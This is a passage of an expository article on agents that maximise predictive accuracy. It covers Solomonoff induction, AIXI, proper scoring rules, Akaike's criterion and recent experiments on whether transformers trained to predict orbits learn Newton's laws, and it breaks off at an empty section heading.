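# Agents That Maximise Predictive Accuracy: Formal Models and Their Behaviour

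## Agents, scores and the ideal predictor

A prediction-maximising agent's sole objective is to predict accurately. It takes any other action, such as gathering data, repairing a sensor or staying where it is, because it expects that action to improve its predictions. The idea belongs to the mathematical theory of rational agents. Its central formal model is the prediction-seeking agent, which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau defined in 2011. This agent earns 1 for each observation it predicts correctly and 0 for each it does not.

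An agent built only to predict accurately is interesting for two reasons. Success in prediction is a common test of a scientific theory, so one might hope that such an agent would become something like a scientist. But an agent that can act can also improve its accuracy by making the world, or its own view of the world, easier to predict. Assessing either possibility requires precise definitions of "agent" and "accuracy". It also helps to know how well any system could predict with unlimited computing power.

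### An agent and a lamp

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) treats an agent and its environment as two systems that exchange symbols in numbered cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and then the environment returns an observation.

Suppose a machine controls a lamp with a loose wire. Once a minute it takes one of two actions, waiting or pressing a repair button. A light sensor then sends it one of two observations, "on" or "off". Until the machine presses the button, the lamp is on with probability 0.7 each minute, whatever happened in earlier minutes. When it presses the button, the lamp is off for that minute and on in every minute afterwards. The environment is everything outside the machine that determines these probabilities, here the lamp, wire, button and sensor. Formally, it is a function, usually written μ, that gives the probability of the next observation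 based on the latest action and all earlier actions and observations.

The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. If an agent can press a button or wait each minute, and then sees whether a lamp is on or off, its history after three minutes might be "wait, on, wait, off, press, off". A policy assigns an action to every possible history, such as "press the button as soon as the lamp has failed once, and otherwise wait". A utility function assigns each history a number, which the agent tries to make large. If that number is the minutes of light, the history above has utility 1.

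The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts utility when it chooses an action. Given a horizon, an agent that knows its environment can find the best action by working backwards. At the horizon the value of a history $h$ is its utility. At any earlier point it is

$$V(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{o}\mu(o\mid h,a)\,V(h\,a\,o),$$

that is, for each action $a$ the agent averages the value of what may follow over the possible observations $o$, and then it picks the action with the highest average.

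Changing the horizon can change which action the machine chooses. If utility is measured in minutes of light, a machine with a one-minute horizon waits, because waiting brings 0.7 of a minute of light on average and pressing brings none. With a three-minute horizon it still waits, since waiting brings 2.1 minutes on average and pressing brings 2. With a four-minute horizon it presses, since pressing brings 3 minutes and waiting brings 2.8. Hutter gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded only when it wins a game, and which plays very badly if it looks no further than the next reward.

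### Prediction as a means and prediction as the end

Most agents in this literature predict because prediction helps them earn reward. Hutter (2012) argues in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that intelligent actions rest on informed decisions, good decisions require predictions, and predictions usually come from models learned from past observations. The standard example is AIXI, an agent that receives a numerical reward as part of each observation and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to its horizon. Since AIXI does not know its environment, it takes that expectation over all computable environments, weighting each by 2 to the power of minus the length of its program.

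AIXI therefore has to predict well, but accurate predictions matter to it only for the reward they bring. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives an example of how much the most rewarding choice can differ from the most accurate one. A test puts a patient's chance of cancer at 10 per cent. A missed cancer carries a loss of 1, and a needless treatment carries a loss of 0.01. Declaring cancer has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, while declaring the patient healthy has an expected loss of 0.1. The best declaration is therefore "cancer", even though it has a 90 per cent chance of being false.

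A prediction-maximising agent has no such further stake. If the utility function of the machine with the lamp is changed to the number of minutes in which it correctly guesses the sensor's reading, while its environment and method of choice stay the same, it will now press the button at once. It will do so even with a horizon of one minute, because it can predict the reading with certainty after pressing but is right only 70 per cent of the time after waiting.

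### Three ways to score a prediction

"Correctly guessed" is one of several measures of accuracy, which reward different things. Suppose the machine waits, so the lamp will be on with probability 0.7. The machine must report a probability *p* for "on". Let *y* = 1 if the lamp is on and *y* = 0 if it is off.

The crudest score counts correct guesses. A forecast *p* above one half counts as a guess of "on", one below one half counts as a guess of "off", and each correct guess scores a point. The quadratic score, often called the Brier score, is a penalty of (*p* − *y*)². The log score, also called surprise, is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits, so it is one bit for an event given probability one half and three bits for an event given probability one eighth.

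Here is what each report earns or costs on average when the true probability is 0.7.

| Reported probability of "on" | Correct guesses (higher is better) | Quadratic penalty | Log penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.370 | 1.370 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.220 | 0.912 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.881 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.250 | 1.103 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.300 | infinite |

Both expected penalties are lowest at the honest report, *p* = 0.7. For the quadratic score, the expected penalty 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*² equals 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)², which is smallest when *p* = 0.7. For the log score, setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives 0.7/*p* = 0.3/(1 − *p*), whose only solution is *p* = 0.7. The count of correct guesses, however, is the same for every report above one half, so it rewards a forecaster for identifying the likelier outcome but not for estimating how much likelier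 it is. Mixing guesses to match the odds lowers accuracy. A machine that guesses "on" 70 per cent of the time and "off" 30 per cent is right in 0.49 + 0.09 = 58 per cent of cases, while one that always guesses "on" is right in 70 per cent.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and as strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The definition assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Glenn Brier, writing for meteorologists in 1950, with the first attempt at a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest. I. J. Good's log score followed in 1952, and John McCarthy stated the general concept clearly in 1956.

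The count of correct guesses is proper but not strictly proper, so it does not measure confidence. Some other scores have a worse fault, which is that they reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives an example of such an improper score, equivalent to the penalty |*p* − *y*| but with higher values being better. In the lamp example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.7 − 0.4*p*. This is lowest at *p* = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty.

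*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes the result that every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mixture of elementary scores. For a given outcome, an elementary score depends only on whether the report is above or below some threshold. The count of correct guesses uses only the threshold one half. The quadratic score gives every threshold between 0 and 1 the same weight, while the log score gives thresholds weights that grow without limit as they approach 0 or 1.

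The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns probability zero to something that then occurs, and this can change which forecaster ranks higher. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. On the quadratic score, the Korean Space Weather Agency did slightly better than Trinity College Dublin, with a mean penalty of 0.184 against 0.193. On the log score, Dublin's penalty was 0.587 and the Korean agency's was infinite. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unreasonable to treat such a zero as "an unforgivable sin". Whether he was right depends on how the forecasts are used, but the question matters less for the ideal predictor, which never gives probability zero to anything that a program could print.

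### Solomonoff induction

A passive predictor is a system that forecasts a sequence it cannot influence. For example, a machine might watch a lamp in a building across the street and try to predict when it will be on, when nothing the machine does or announces affects the lamp. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer to how well such a predictor could do if it knew nothing about the sequence beforehand and had unlimited time to compute. Leonid Levin gave that answer a rigorous mathematical form a few years later. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reviews this history and the philosophical claims that people have built on it.

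The hypotheses are all the programs that print a string of "on" and "off" when run on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2 to the minus ℓ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program gets 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The theory counts programs so that none is the beginning of another, which means the weights add up to at most 1. Shorter programs start with more weight, in the spirit of Occam's razor, and no program starts at zero.

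Then observations arrive. Each one eliminates the programs that printed something else at that position, and the survivors keep their relative weights. To predict, the machine adds up the weight of all surviving programs that print "on" next and divides it by the weight of all the survivors. In symbols, with $U$ for the universal machine and $x$ for the string so far,

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x}2^{-\ell(p)},\qquad \xi(\text{on}\mid x)=\frac{\xi(x\text{ followed by on})}{\xi(x)}.$$

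If the machine must make a single guess, it chooses the one with the least expected loss under these probabilities (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011, *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*). When every wrong guess incurs the same loss, this is the most likely outcome.

Solomonoff's construction uses only deterministic programs, but it can also represent processes that are not deterministic, such as a lamp with a loose wire. Some of the programs begin with a short instruction that means "copy the rest of the input to the output". If the bits 101 follow, the program prints on, off, on, and other bits give other outputs. Half of all possible continuations agree with the first observation, a quarter agree with the first two, and so on. This family of programs therefore loses half its weight with every observation, as the hypothesis "the lamp follows a fair coin" should. Each observation eliminates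 individual programs, which gradually changes the weights of the families. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) accordingly treats Solomonoff's sum over programs as equivalent to a Bayes mixture, a weighted average of the predictions of many probabilistic hypotheses, reweighted by how well each has predicted.

A mixture of three hypotheses is enough to show how the method works. The first is that the lamp is always on, the second is that it alternates between on and off, starting with on, and the third is that a fair coin decides its state each minute. Their starting weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as if they took programs of one, two and two bits. Over three minutes the machine observes on, off, on. Each row shows the weights before that minute's observation.

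| Minute | Always on | On and off in turn | Fair coin | Mixture's probability of "on" | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.875 | on |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.643 | off |
| 3 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.900 | on |
| 4 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.056 | |

Each weight in a new row is the weight from the previous row, multiplied by the probability that its hypothesis gave to what happened and divided by the probability that the mixture gave to it. In minute 2 the lamp is off. "Always on" gave this probability 0, so its weight falls to 0 and stays there. "On and off in turn" gave it probability 1, so its weight becomes 0.286 / 0.357, or 0.8. The coin hypothesis gave it one half, and its weight becomes 0.2. The coin's weight never reaches 0, since no sequence contradicts that hypothesis, but it shrinks each time the alternating hypothesis is right. By minute 4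 the mixture gives "off" a probability of 94 per cent.

The machine's total log penalty over the three minutes is 0.19 + 1.49 + 0.15 = 1.83 bits. A predictor that gave probability 1 to the lamp alternating from the start would have had a penalty of zero. Sterkenburg proves that, on every sequence, the total log penalty of a mixture exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight. Here the starting weight is 1/4, and minus its base-2 logarithm is 2, so the difference can be at most 2 bits. The bound holds because the mixture's probability for a sequence is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is the hypothesis's starting weight times its own probability for the sequence, so the sum is at least as large as that term.

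### How many mistakes the ideal predictor makes

When the hypotheses are programs, the starting weight of each one depends on how short a program can express it. Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, measures this as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million ones has a complexity of only about 29 bits, plus a constant that depends on the machine, because the program needs to contain little more than the number one million. A typical string of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. The complexity *K*(μ) of a source is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities μ with which the source produces its symbols.

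Hutter states the main results in these terms. Let a source μ produce a sequence of "on" and "off", and compare in each minute the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to "off" with the true one. The expected squared differences, added up over the whole infinite future, satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\big[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$$

up to an additive constant. An infinite sum of squares can stay finite only if the terms shrink towards zero, so the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones. The bound gives a budget for errors as well. For a source of 100 bits the budget is about 35, and since a miss of 0.1 uses up 0.01 of it, the expected number of minutes in which the mixture is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, out of all the minutes there will ever be.

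A second bound concerns losses. Let each guess incur a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Write $L_\mu$ for the expected total loss, over some number of guesses, of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, and $L_\xi$ for that of Solomonoff's. Then

$$0\;\le\;L_\xi-L_\mu\;\le\;2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+2\sqrt{L_\mu\,\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)}.$$

Suppose that the lamp across the street is on 70 per cent of the time and that its source has a complexity of 100 bits. An informed predictor guesses "on" every minute and makes about 3,000 mistakes in 10,000 minutes. The bound allows Solomonoff's predictor about 1,050 more. Over a million minutes, the informed predictor makes about 300,000 mistakes and the bound allows about 9,260 more. The allowed excess per guess falls from about 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent, and it keeps falling roughly in inverse proportion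 to the square root of the number of guesses.

These figures are pessimistic for such a lamp. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the square-root term is due to sources whose probabilities come close to one half, where a tiny misjudgment can produce the wrong guess. If the probabilities always stay at least ε away from one half, the expected number of extra mistakes over all time has a fixed limit. For the lamp, with ε = 0.2 and again 100 bits, that limit is about 347.

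For a source with no randomness, the informed predictor makes no mistakes and the square-root term is zero. The bound is then 2 ln 2, or about 1.4, mistakes per bit of the program that generates the sequence, as Leike also notes. A cruder argument gives a tighter bound. Whenever the mixture's most likely guess is wrong, the mixture had given the true outcome a probability of at most one half, so its surprise is at least one bit. Its total surprise is at most the length of the program in bits, so it cannot make more mistakes than the program has bits.

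A predictor can make few mistakes and still be slow to become certain. On a computable sequence, the mixture's probability for the correct next symbol tends to 1, but Leike points out that it converges more slowly than any computable function. This is because some hypothesis of moderate length that predicts an exception always keeps a little weight.

All these bounds also depend on the chosen machine. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this with a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. The carrot gets probability 1/2 under a code that first separates fruit from vegetables, but 1/3 under a code with one letter for each object. Switching between universal machines changes *K* by at most a constant, because each machine can imitate the other with a translation program of fixed length. But the constant can be large, and Leike concludes that it rules out any finite-time guarantee that holds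 regardless of the machine.

### What the bounds assume

The convergence and loss bounds assume that the source is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities, though nobody needs to know which program. A lamp that is on 70 per cent of the time qualifies, and so do the digits of π. Sterkenburg considers it hard to evaluate whether nature as a whole qualifies. The assumption is not always necessary. Leike gives the example of a coin whose bias is an incomputable number, which Solomonoff's predictor still predicts well because there are computable biases arbitrarily close to the true one.

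The result about log penalties holds on every sequence, even if the source of the sequence is not computable. The mixture may predict such a sequence badly, but because it contains every computable predictor as a hypothesis, no computable predictor can do better than it by more than a fixed number of bits. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach argued that we cannot show that induction will succeed, only that it will succeed if any method does.

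The bounds also assume that the predictor is passive. They compare Solomonoff's predictor with an informed one on the same sequence, such as the states of the lamp across the street, which neither predictor can affect. If the predictors had a button that controlled the lamp, two that acted differently would see different sequences. Hutter notes that no acting agent can have a loss bound of this kind.

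### Why nobody can run it

Solomonoff's predictor is an ideal in the strict sense that no computer program can carry it out. The reason goes back to an argument that Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. If a predictor is a computer program, a person who controls the lamp can run a copy of it each minute and put the lamp into whichever state the program gives the lower probability (at a tie, either will do). The predictor then never gives the true state a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit every minute for ever. The lamp's behaviour is still computable, because the person is only following a program. Every computable predictor therefore fails in this way on some computable sequence, and since Solomonoff's mixture fails on none of them, it is not computable.

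The ideal predictor can be approximated. In the procedure Leike and Hutter describe, all programs run in parallel, and whenever one has printed the string observed so far, its weight is added to a running total. The total only rises, and in the limit it reaches the true value of ξ for that string. A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, which also converges but may move up and down on the way. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print something at the next, so whoever stops the computation has no general way to tell how far the estimate is from the true value. Some programs never print anything, or stop after a few symbols, so the probabilities of "on" and "off" add up to slightly less than 1 until they are rescaled.

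## Does rewarding prediction lead to general theories?

There is a good argument, based on Solomonoff's predictor, that rewarding prediction leads to general theories. The predictor gives short programs more initial weight than long ones, and a general theory is a short program that accounts for a great many observations. Rewarding prediction should therefore also reward general theories. It is harder to say how general a theory the reward favours.

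### A rule against a table

Suppose someone records whether a lamp is on or off each minute for 1,000 minutes, and two programs reproduce the whole record. The first uses the rule "off in every seventh minute and on in all the others" and is 50 bits long. The second lists the observations one by one and is 1,000 bits long. Both fit the record perfectly, so their accuracy so far gives no reason to prefer either.

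However, the rule starts with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ and the table with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. No observation has contradicted either program, so the rule's weight is still 2⁹⁵⁰ (about 10²⁸⁶) times the table's.

For minute 1,001 the rule predicts "off", since 1,001 is a multiple of seven. The table has no entry for that minute, and adding "on" would make it exactly as long as adding "off". The extended tables therefore split their tiny weight evenly between the two, and the mixture follows the rule's prediction.

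The rule does not have this advantage at first. Here is how the two compare as the record grows, leaving out all other programs and the few bits that mean "copy the list that follows".

| Minutes observed | Weight of the rule | Combined weight of surviving tables | Mixture's probability for the rule's next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 0.5005 |
| 50 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 0.75 |
| 60 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 0.9995 |
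| 1,000 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 − 2⁻⁹⁵¹ |

Solomonoff's choice to give short programs more weight is less arbitrary than it looks, though a sceptic may object that it assumes what the argument should prove. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tables of 1,000 bits, and their weights cannot add up to more than 1, so under any scheme the average starting weight of a table is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. There are at most 2⁵⁰ rules of 50 bits, so their average starting weight can be as high as 2⁻⁵⁰. One could give a particular table a large weight in advance, but would be unlikely to pick the correct one without knowing what the lamp was going to do.

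The program "follow the rule up to minute 1,000 and do the opposite afterwards" is a more serious alternative to the rule than the table is. It also fits everything observed, and it is perhaps 20 bits longer than the rule, because it must state the number and the switch. The mixture therefore gives it about a millionth of the rule's weight, which is still far more than the table gets.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, applies this reasoning to gravitation. The theory implies that apples fall on planets in other galaxies. Nobody can currently check this, but everybody believes it because a theory with separate laws for those apples would be more complicated. Schmidhuber concludes that physicists accept theories for their simplicity, since many alternatives match the data equally well.

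The saving grows when one rule covers many cases. Suppose ten lamps all go off every seventh minute but start their counts at different times. Ten separate rules take 500 bits. One common rule takes 50 bits, plus about 3 bits per lamp for its starting time, or about 80 in all. When an eleventh lamp appears, a predictor that has learned the common rule needs only about 3 more bits to predict it, while one that starts afresh needs 50. A general theory improves prediction in the sense that what the predictor learned from the first ten lamps removes most of the surprise the eleventh would have caused.

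For the ideal predictor, predicting well and compressing well are nearly the same. Hutter (2009) notes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that short programs dominate Solomonoff's mixture. The mixture's total log loss on a string therefore equals the string's Kolmogorov complexity, up to a term that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

### Akaike's criterion

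A second argument for simple theories does not require assigning weights to programs. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, consider the problem of fitting a curve to scattered points. They argue that the data can support a choice of the curve's form, because a result that Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973 lets one estimate from the data how well each form will predict. On the traditional view, the form has to be chosen on other grounds, such as prior probabilities or a taste for simplicity.

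Take a family of curves, such as all straight lines, and find the member that fits best. Let $L$ be the probability that this best member gives to the data and $k$ the number of parameters that one adjusted to find it. Akaike's estimate of the family's accuracy on new data of the same kind is

$$\log L-k.$$

An example with a spring shows where the $k$ comes from. Suppose we hang ten different weights from the spring, one at a time, and measure its length with each. Each step in weight stretches the spring by 1 mm, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 mm. We then fit four kinds of curve to the ten readings and use each to predict ten new readings with the same weights. The table gives the average results, with Akaike's score in natural logarithms and without a constant that all four curves share.

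| Curve | Adjustable parameters | Total squared error, old readings | Total squared error, new readings | Akaike's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant length | 1 | 91.5 | 93.5 | −46.75 |
| Straight line | 2 | 8 | 12 | −6 |
| Parabola | 3 | 7 | 13 | −6.5 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 10 | 0 | 20 | −10 |

The polynomial passes through every old reading exactly but predicts new ones worse than the line. Each adjustable parameter fits some of the noise in the old readings, which lowers the squared error on them by one unit and raises the error on new readings by one unit. For a curve with $k$ parameters, the error on the old readings is therefore 2$k$ units lower than on new ones, which makes the log-likelihood $k$ units too high. Subtracting $k$ corrects this, so the score in every row equals minus half the error on the new readings, although it is calculated from only the old ones.

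The criterion favours unified theories for the same reason. Suppose ten springs are of the same make. One theory gives them all a single stiffness, and another gives each its own, which adds nine parameters. If the springs are identical, the extra parameters raise the log-likelihood by 4.5 on average, but the criterion subtracts 9 for them. Separate stiffnesses improve the score on average only if the springs differ enough to raise the log-likelihood by more than 9.

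Akaike's estimate applies only to new data gathered in the same way as the old, which in the example means readings at the same ten weights. If an eleventh weight is used, one step heavier than any before, the straight line typically misses the new reading by about 1.2 mm. The polynomial typically misses it by about 430 mm, because extending a ninth-degree curve by one step multiplies the errors of the old readings by factors of up to 252. The simpler curve therefore has a modest advantage within the range of the data and a much larger one outside it, but an agent that only ever meets the original ten weights gets only the modest advantage.

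### Predictions without a theory

A good predictor need not arrive at a single simple theory, even where simple theories predict best. Schmidhuber gives the example of a mixture of 1,000 commercial programs that forecast the stock market. If one of them is close to the truth, the mixture soon predicts almost as well as that program, so its owner can get rich without knowing which program it is or learning how the market works. With equal starting weights, the bound from the previous section implies that the mixture's total log penalty exceeds that program's by at most about 10 bits.

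Solomonoff's mixture is the same on a larger scale. One could call the program with the most weight the theory, but the reward does not require this step. Hutter therefore distinguishes finding a model that explains the data from forecasting, though he notes that people mostly use models to forecast.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that prediction alone lacks something essential. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) he imagines an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could give it a spaceship design and learn that the ship would explode at take-off. The oracle could not supply a better design, and to find one the engineers would have to understand how the ship was supposed to work. Deutsch adds that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it gives the result of any experiment we carry out, and that we still need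 theories.

Instrumentalists, who hold that the point of science is accurate prediction and not true theories, reply that the engineers can ask the oracle what would happen with a thicker fuel tank, a different valve, or both. They argue that the answers to enough such questions contain everything the explanation was supposed to add.

A ship with 300 yes-or-no design choices has about 10⁹⁰ possible designs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could ask about them all, and without a theory of how the ship works, nobody would know which to try. An instrumentalist can accept this and value theories as aids to search. That would not satisfy Deutsch, who considers understanding an aim of science in its own right.

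A prediction-maximising agent is designed to treat prediction as the only goal, as instrumentalists do. It gets no reward for building a spaceship or for understanding, so it will form theories only where they are the most efficient way to predict. The oracle doesn't need efficiency, but any real predictor does, because it cannot store the answers to all experiments. This gives it a reason to prefer a compact law to a list of results, but not to state the law in a form that anyone else could read.

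### Watching and intervening

Predicting what one will see is also different from predicting what would happen if one interfered. Suppose the house with the lamp also has a radio, and a neighbour has noticed over many months that the two are always on or off together. One switch might feed both, or the radio's current might run through the bulb. Both hypotheses give the same probability to everything the neighbour has seen, so the ratio between their weights has not changed.

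The two hypotheses predict different results if somebody unscrews the bulb. If one switch feeds both the bulb and the radio, the radio plays on, but if the radio's current runs through the bulb, the radio falls silent. Another million minutes of watching won't show which hypothesis is right, but unscrewing the bulb once will. Until somebody does, the mixture's forecast for that experiment depends only on which hypothesis has the shorter program. An agent could run the experiment itself, but whether it has any motive to depends on what it is rewarded for.

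In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps its losses low under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. The model becomes exact as the agent's performance becomes optimal. In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Richens and colleagues prove a related result about agents that can achieve a wide range of goals requiring many steps. One can extract a predictive model of the environment from such an agent's choices, and the model is more accurate the better the agent performs and the more steps its goals require.

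These theorems support the hope that competence brings understanding, but both assume an agent competent enough to succeed across many changes or many goals. Neither implies that predicting well in one unchanging environment produces a causal model, and the lamp and radio examples show that it need not.

### The orbit experiment

Johannes Kepler's work on orbits is the classic case of good prediction without a deeper theory. In the early seventeenth century he found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where planets would be, but it did not explain why they moved that way or apply to other kinds of motion. Isaac Newton's laws did both. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws.

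They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which turned each orbit into a sequence of symbols. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network that underlies current language models, to predict the next symbol.

On solar systems that were not in its training data, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Compared with a baseline that always predicts the previous position, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and roughly 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

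To find out what these predictions were based on, Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network generalised from a few examples of a new task. Any learner that extrapolates from little data must favour some patterns over others, a tendency known as its inductive bias. One that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour patterns that depend on the system's state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Together, these quantities determine how the system will move.

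The first test used 100 small datasets, each pairing points on orbits with a simple function of the state. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the network on each dataset, training it a little further on the new task, and then compared the copies' predictions on other orbits. A network that used the state would have treated orbits in similar states alike, but this one often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

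In the second test, Vafa and colleagues used the network to predict the force of gravity. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass. Three of the five did not contain the distance between the bodies. When they applied the same procedure to a simple method that had access to the true state, they recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

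The test may have been unfair, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which can't be inferred from orbits when the sun is far heavier than the planet and the planet's mass barely affects its path. Two features of the experiment reduce this concern. The fine-tuning data included two force values from every test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, so that each visibly moved the other. In that network's formula, force fell exponentially with distance rather than with the inverse square.

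Their results for the board game Othello suggest that a network may instead learn which moves are legal next. They trained several networks to predict the next move in recorded games, and the networks' top predictions were legal more than 99 per cent of the time. When they then fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. One would expect this from training that rewards only predicting the next move. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, but the network receives all past moves at every turn, so it never has to remember the board from one turn to the next.

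### Changing the test and changing the training

Two replies to Vafa and colleagues appeared in February 2026, each disputing a different point. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test is flawed because fine-tuning alters the network and so may destroy the knowledge it was meant to reveal. They instead leave the network unchanged and fit a linear probe, a single fixed linear map from the network's internal activity to a physical quantity. They then test the probe on simulations outside the range of the training data.

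With this method they recovered the inverse-square relation, and in the best cases the probes' estimates had a correlation above 0.90 with the true values. For internal energy in a simulated layer of turbulent gas, the best correlation was only 0.83, and methods that alter the network could lower the correlation to about 0.05. When Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment, they found that fine-tuning made the network discard speed and distance, which vary along an orbit, and rely on masses, which stay constant. That would explain why three of the earlier formulas contained a mass and no distance. They also found that fine-tuning can make a network seem to have learned more than it had. The original networks had predicted a simulated supernova poorly, but fine-tuning gave a high apparent accuracy for internal energy because the network could learn the quantity during the test.

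Their evidence weakens the claim that the network had learned nothing about force, but it does not show that the network uses force to predict. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that many quantities may be readable from a network's activity at once, and that a probe cannot identify which ones the network relies on. A quantity that a probe can read out under ideal conditions may still play no part when the network extrapolates to a new task, and a general theory should support such extrapolation.

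Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, agree that the original network failed, but they change the training. Their first complaint is that the network isn't told which of the 7,000 bins are close together in space and has to learn this for every bin. They examined the published network and found that it had learned the layout only roughly. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network can hardly work out a force that depends on the distance between two bodies if it cannot locate them accurately.

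They therefore used plain numerical coordinates, but small errors then fed into later predictions and grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, because the network learned to correct for errors in its input. With a suitable amount of noise, the new version predicted better than the best version with bins for every amount of training data they tried.

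Even so, the network did not become Newtonian until they restricted how far back it could look. The reason lies in the form of Newton's law. Over a short interval Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a(r_t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $a(r_t)$ is the acceleration due to gravity at its present position. A network that sees only the last two positions has to calculate the acceleration. A network that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse and follow it round. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to measure how much of the variation in each kind of quantity they could read from the network.

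| Past positions available | Forces | Shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% | higher |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% | lower |

The results in the last column count against the view that prediction leads to deep theories. The network that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately, because an ellipse drawn through many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Selecting for accuracy on these orbits would therefore have favoured Kepler's account over Newton's.

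The model also succeeded with two positions partly because the researchers already knew that the law they were looking for depends only on present position and velocity, and chose the restriction to match. Every orbit in their data also went round a sun of the same mass. If the mass had varied, two positions would not have been enough, because they determine the planet's velocity but not the strength of the pull on it. The experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can represent Newtonian forces when the training leaves it no easier option, but it gives no reason to think that rewarding accuracy would produce the restriction by itself.

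Another way to change the training is to reward something besides prediction. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers both to predict orbits and to report physical quantities that the researchers had calculated. Adding angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, to these quantities improved long forecasts, even though the forecasts did not use the part of the network that reported it. But estimating a physical quantity more accurately did not always improve long forecasts.

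In a separate set of experiments, Christou and colleagues also built physics into the forecasting process. A network received two images of a swinging pendulum and forecast the next 20 seconds. A version that predicted the features of each successive image had a typical error of 0.88 radians. A version that estimated the pendulum's initial position and velocity, then moved it forward using learned equations of motion, had an error of 0.22 radians. Physical structure can therefore improve accuracy, but here the researchers supplied much of it, including the general form of the equations and labels for the accelerations.

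### Which observations count

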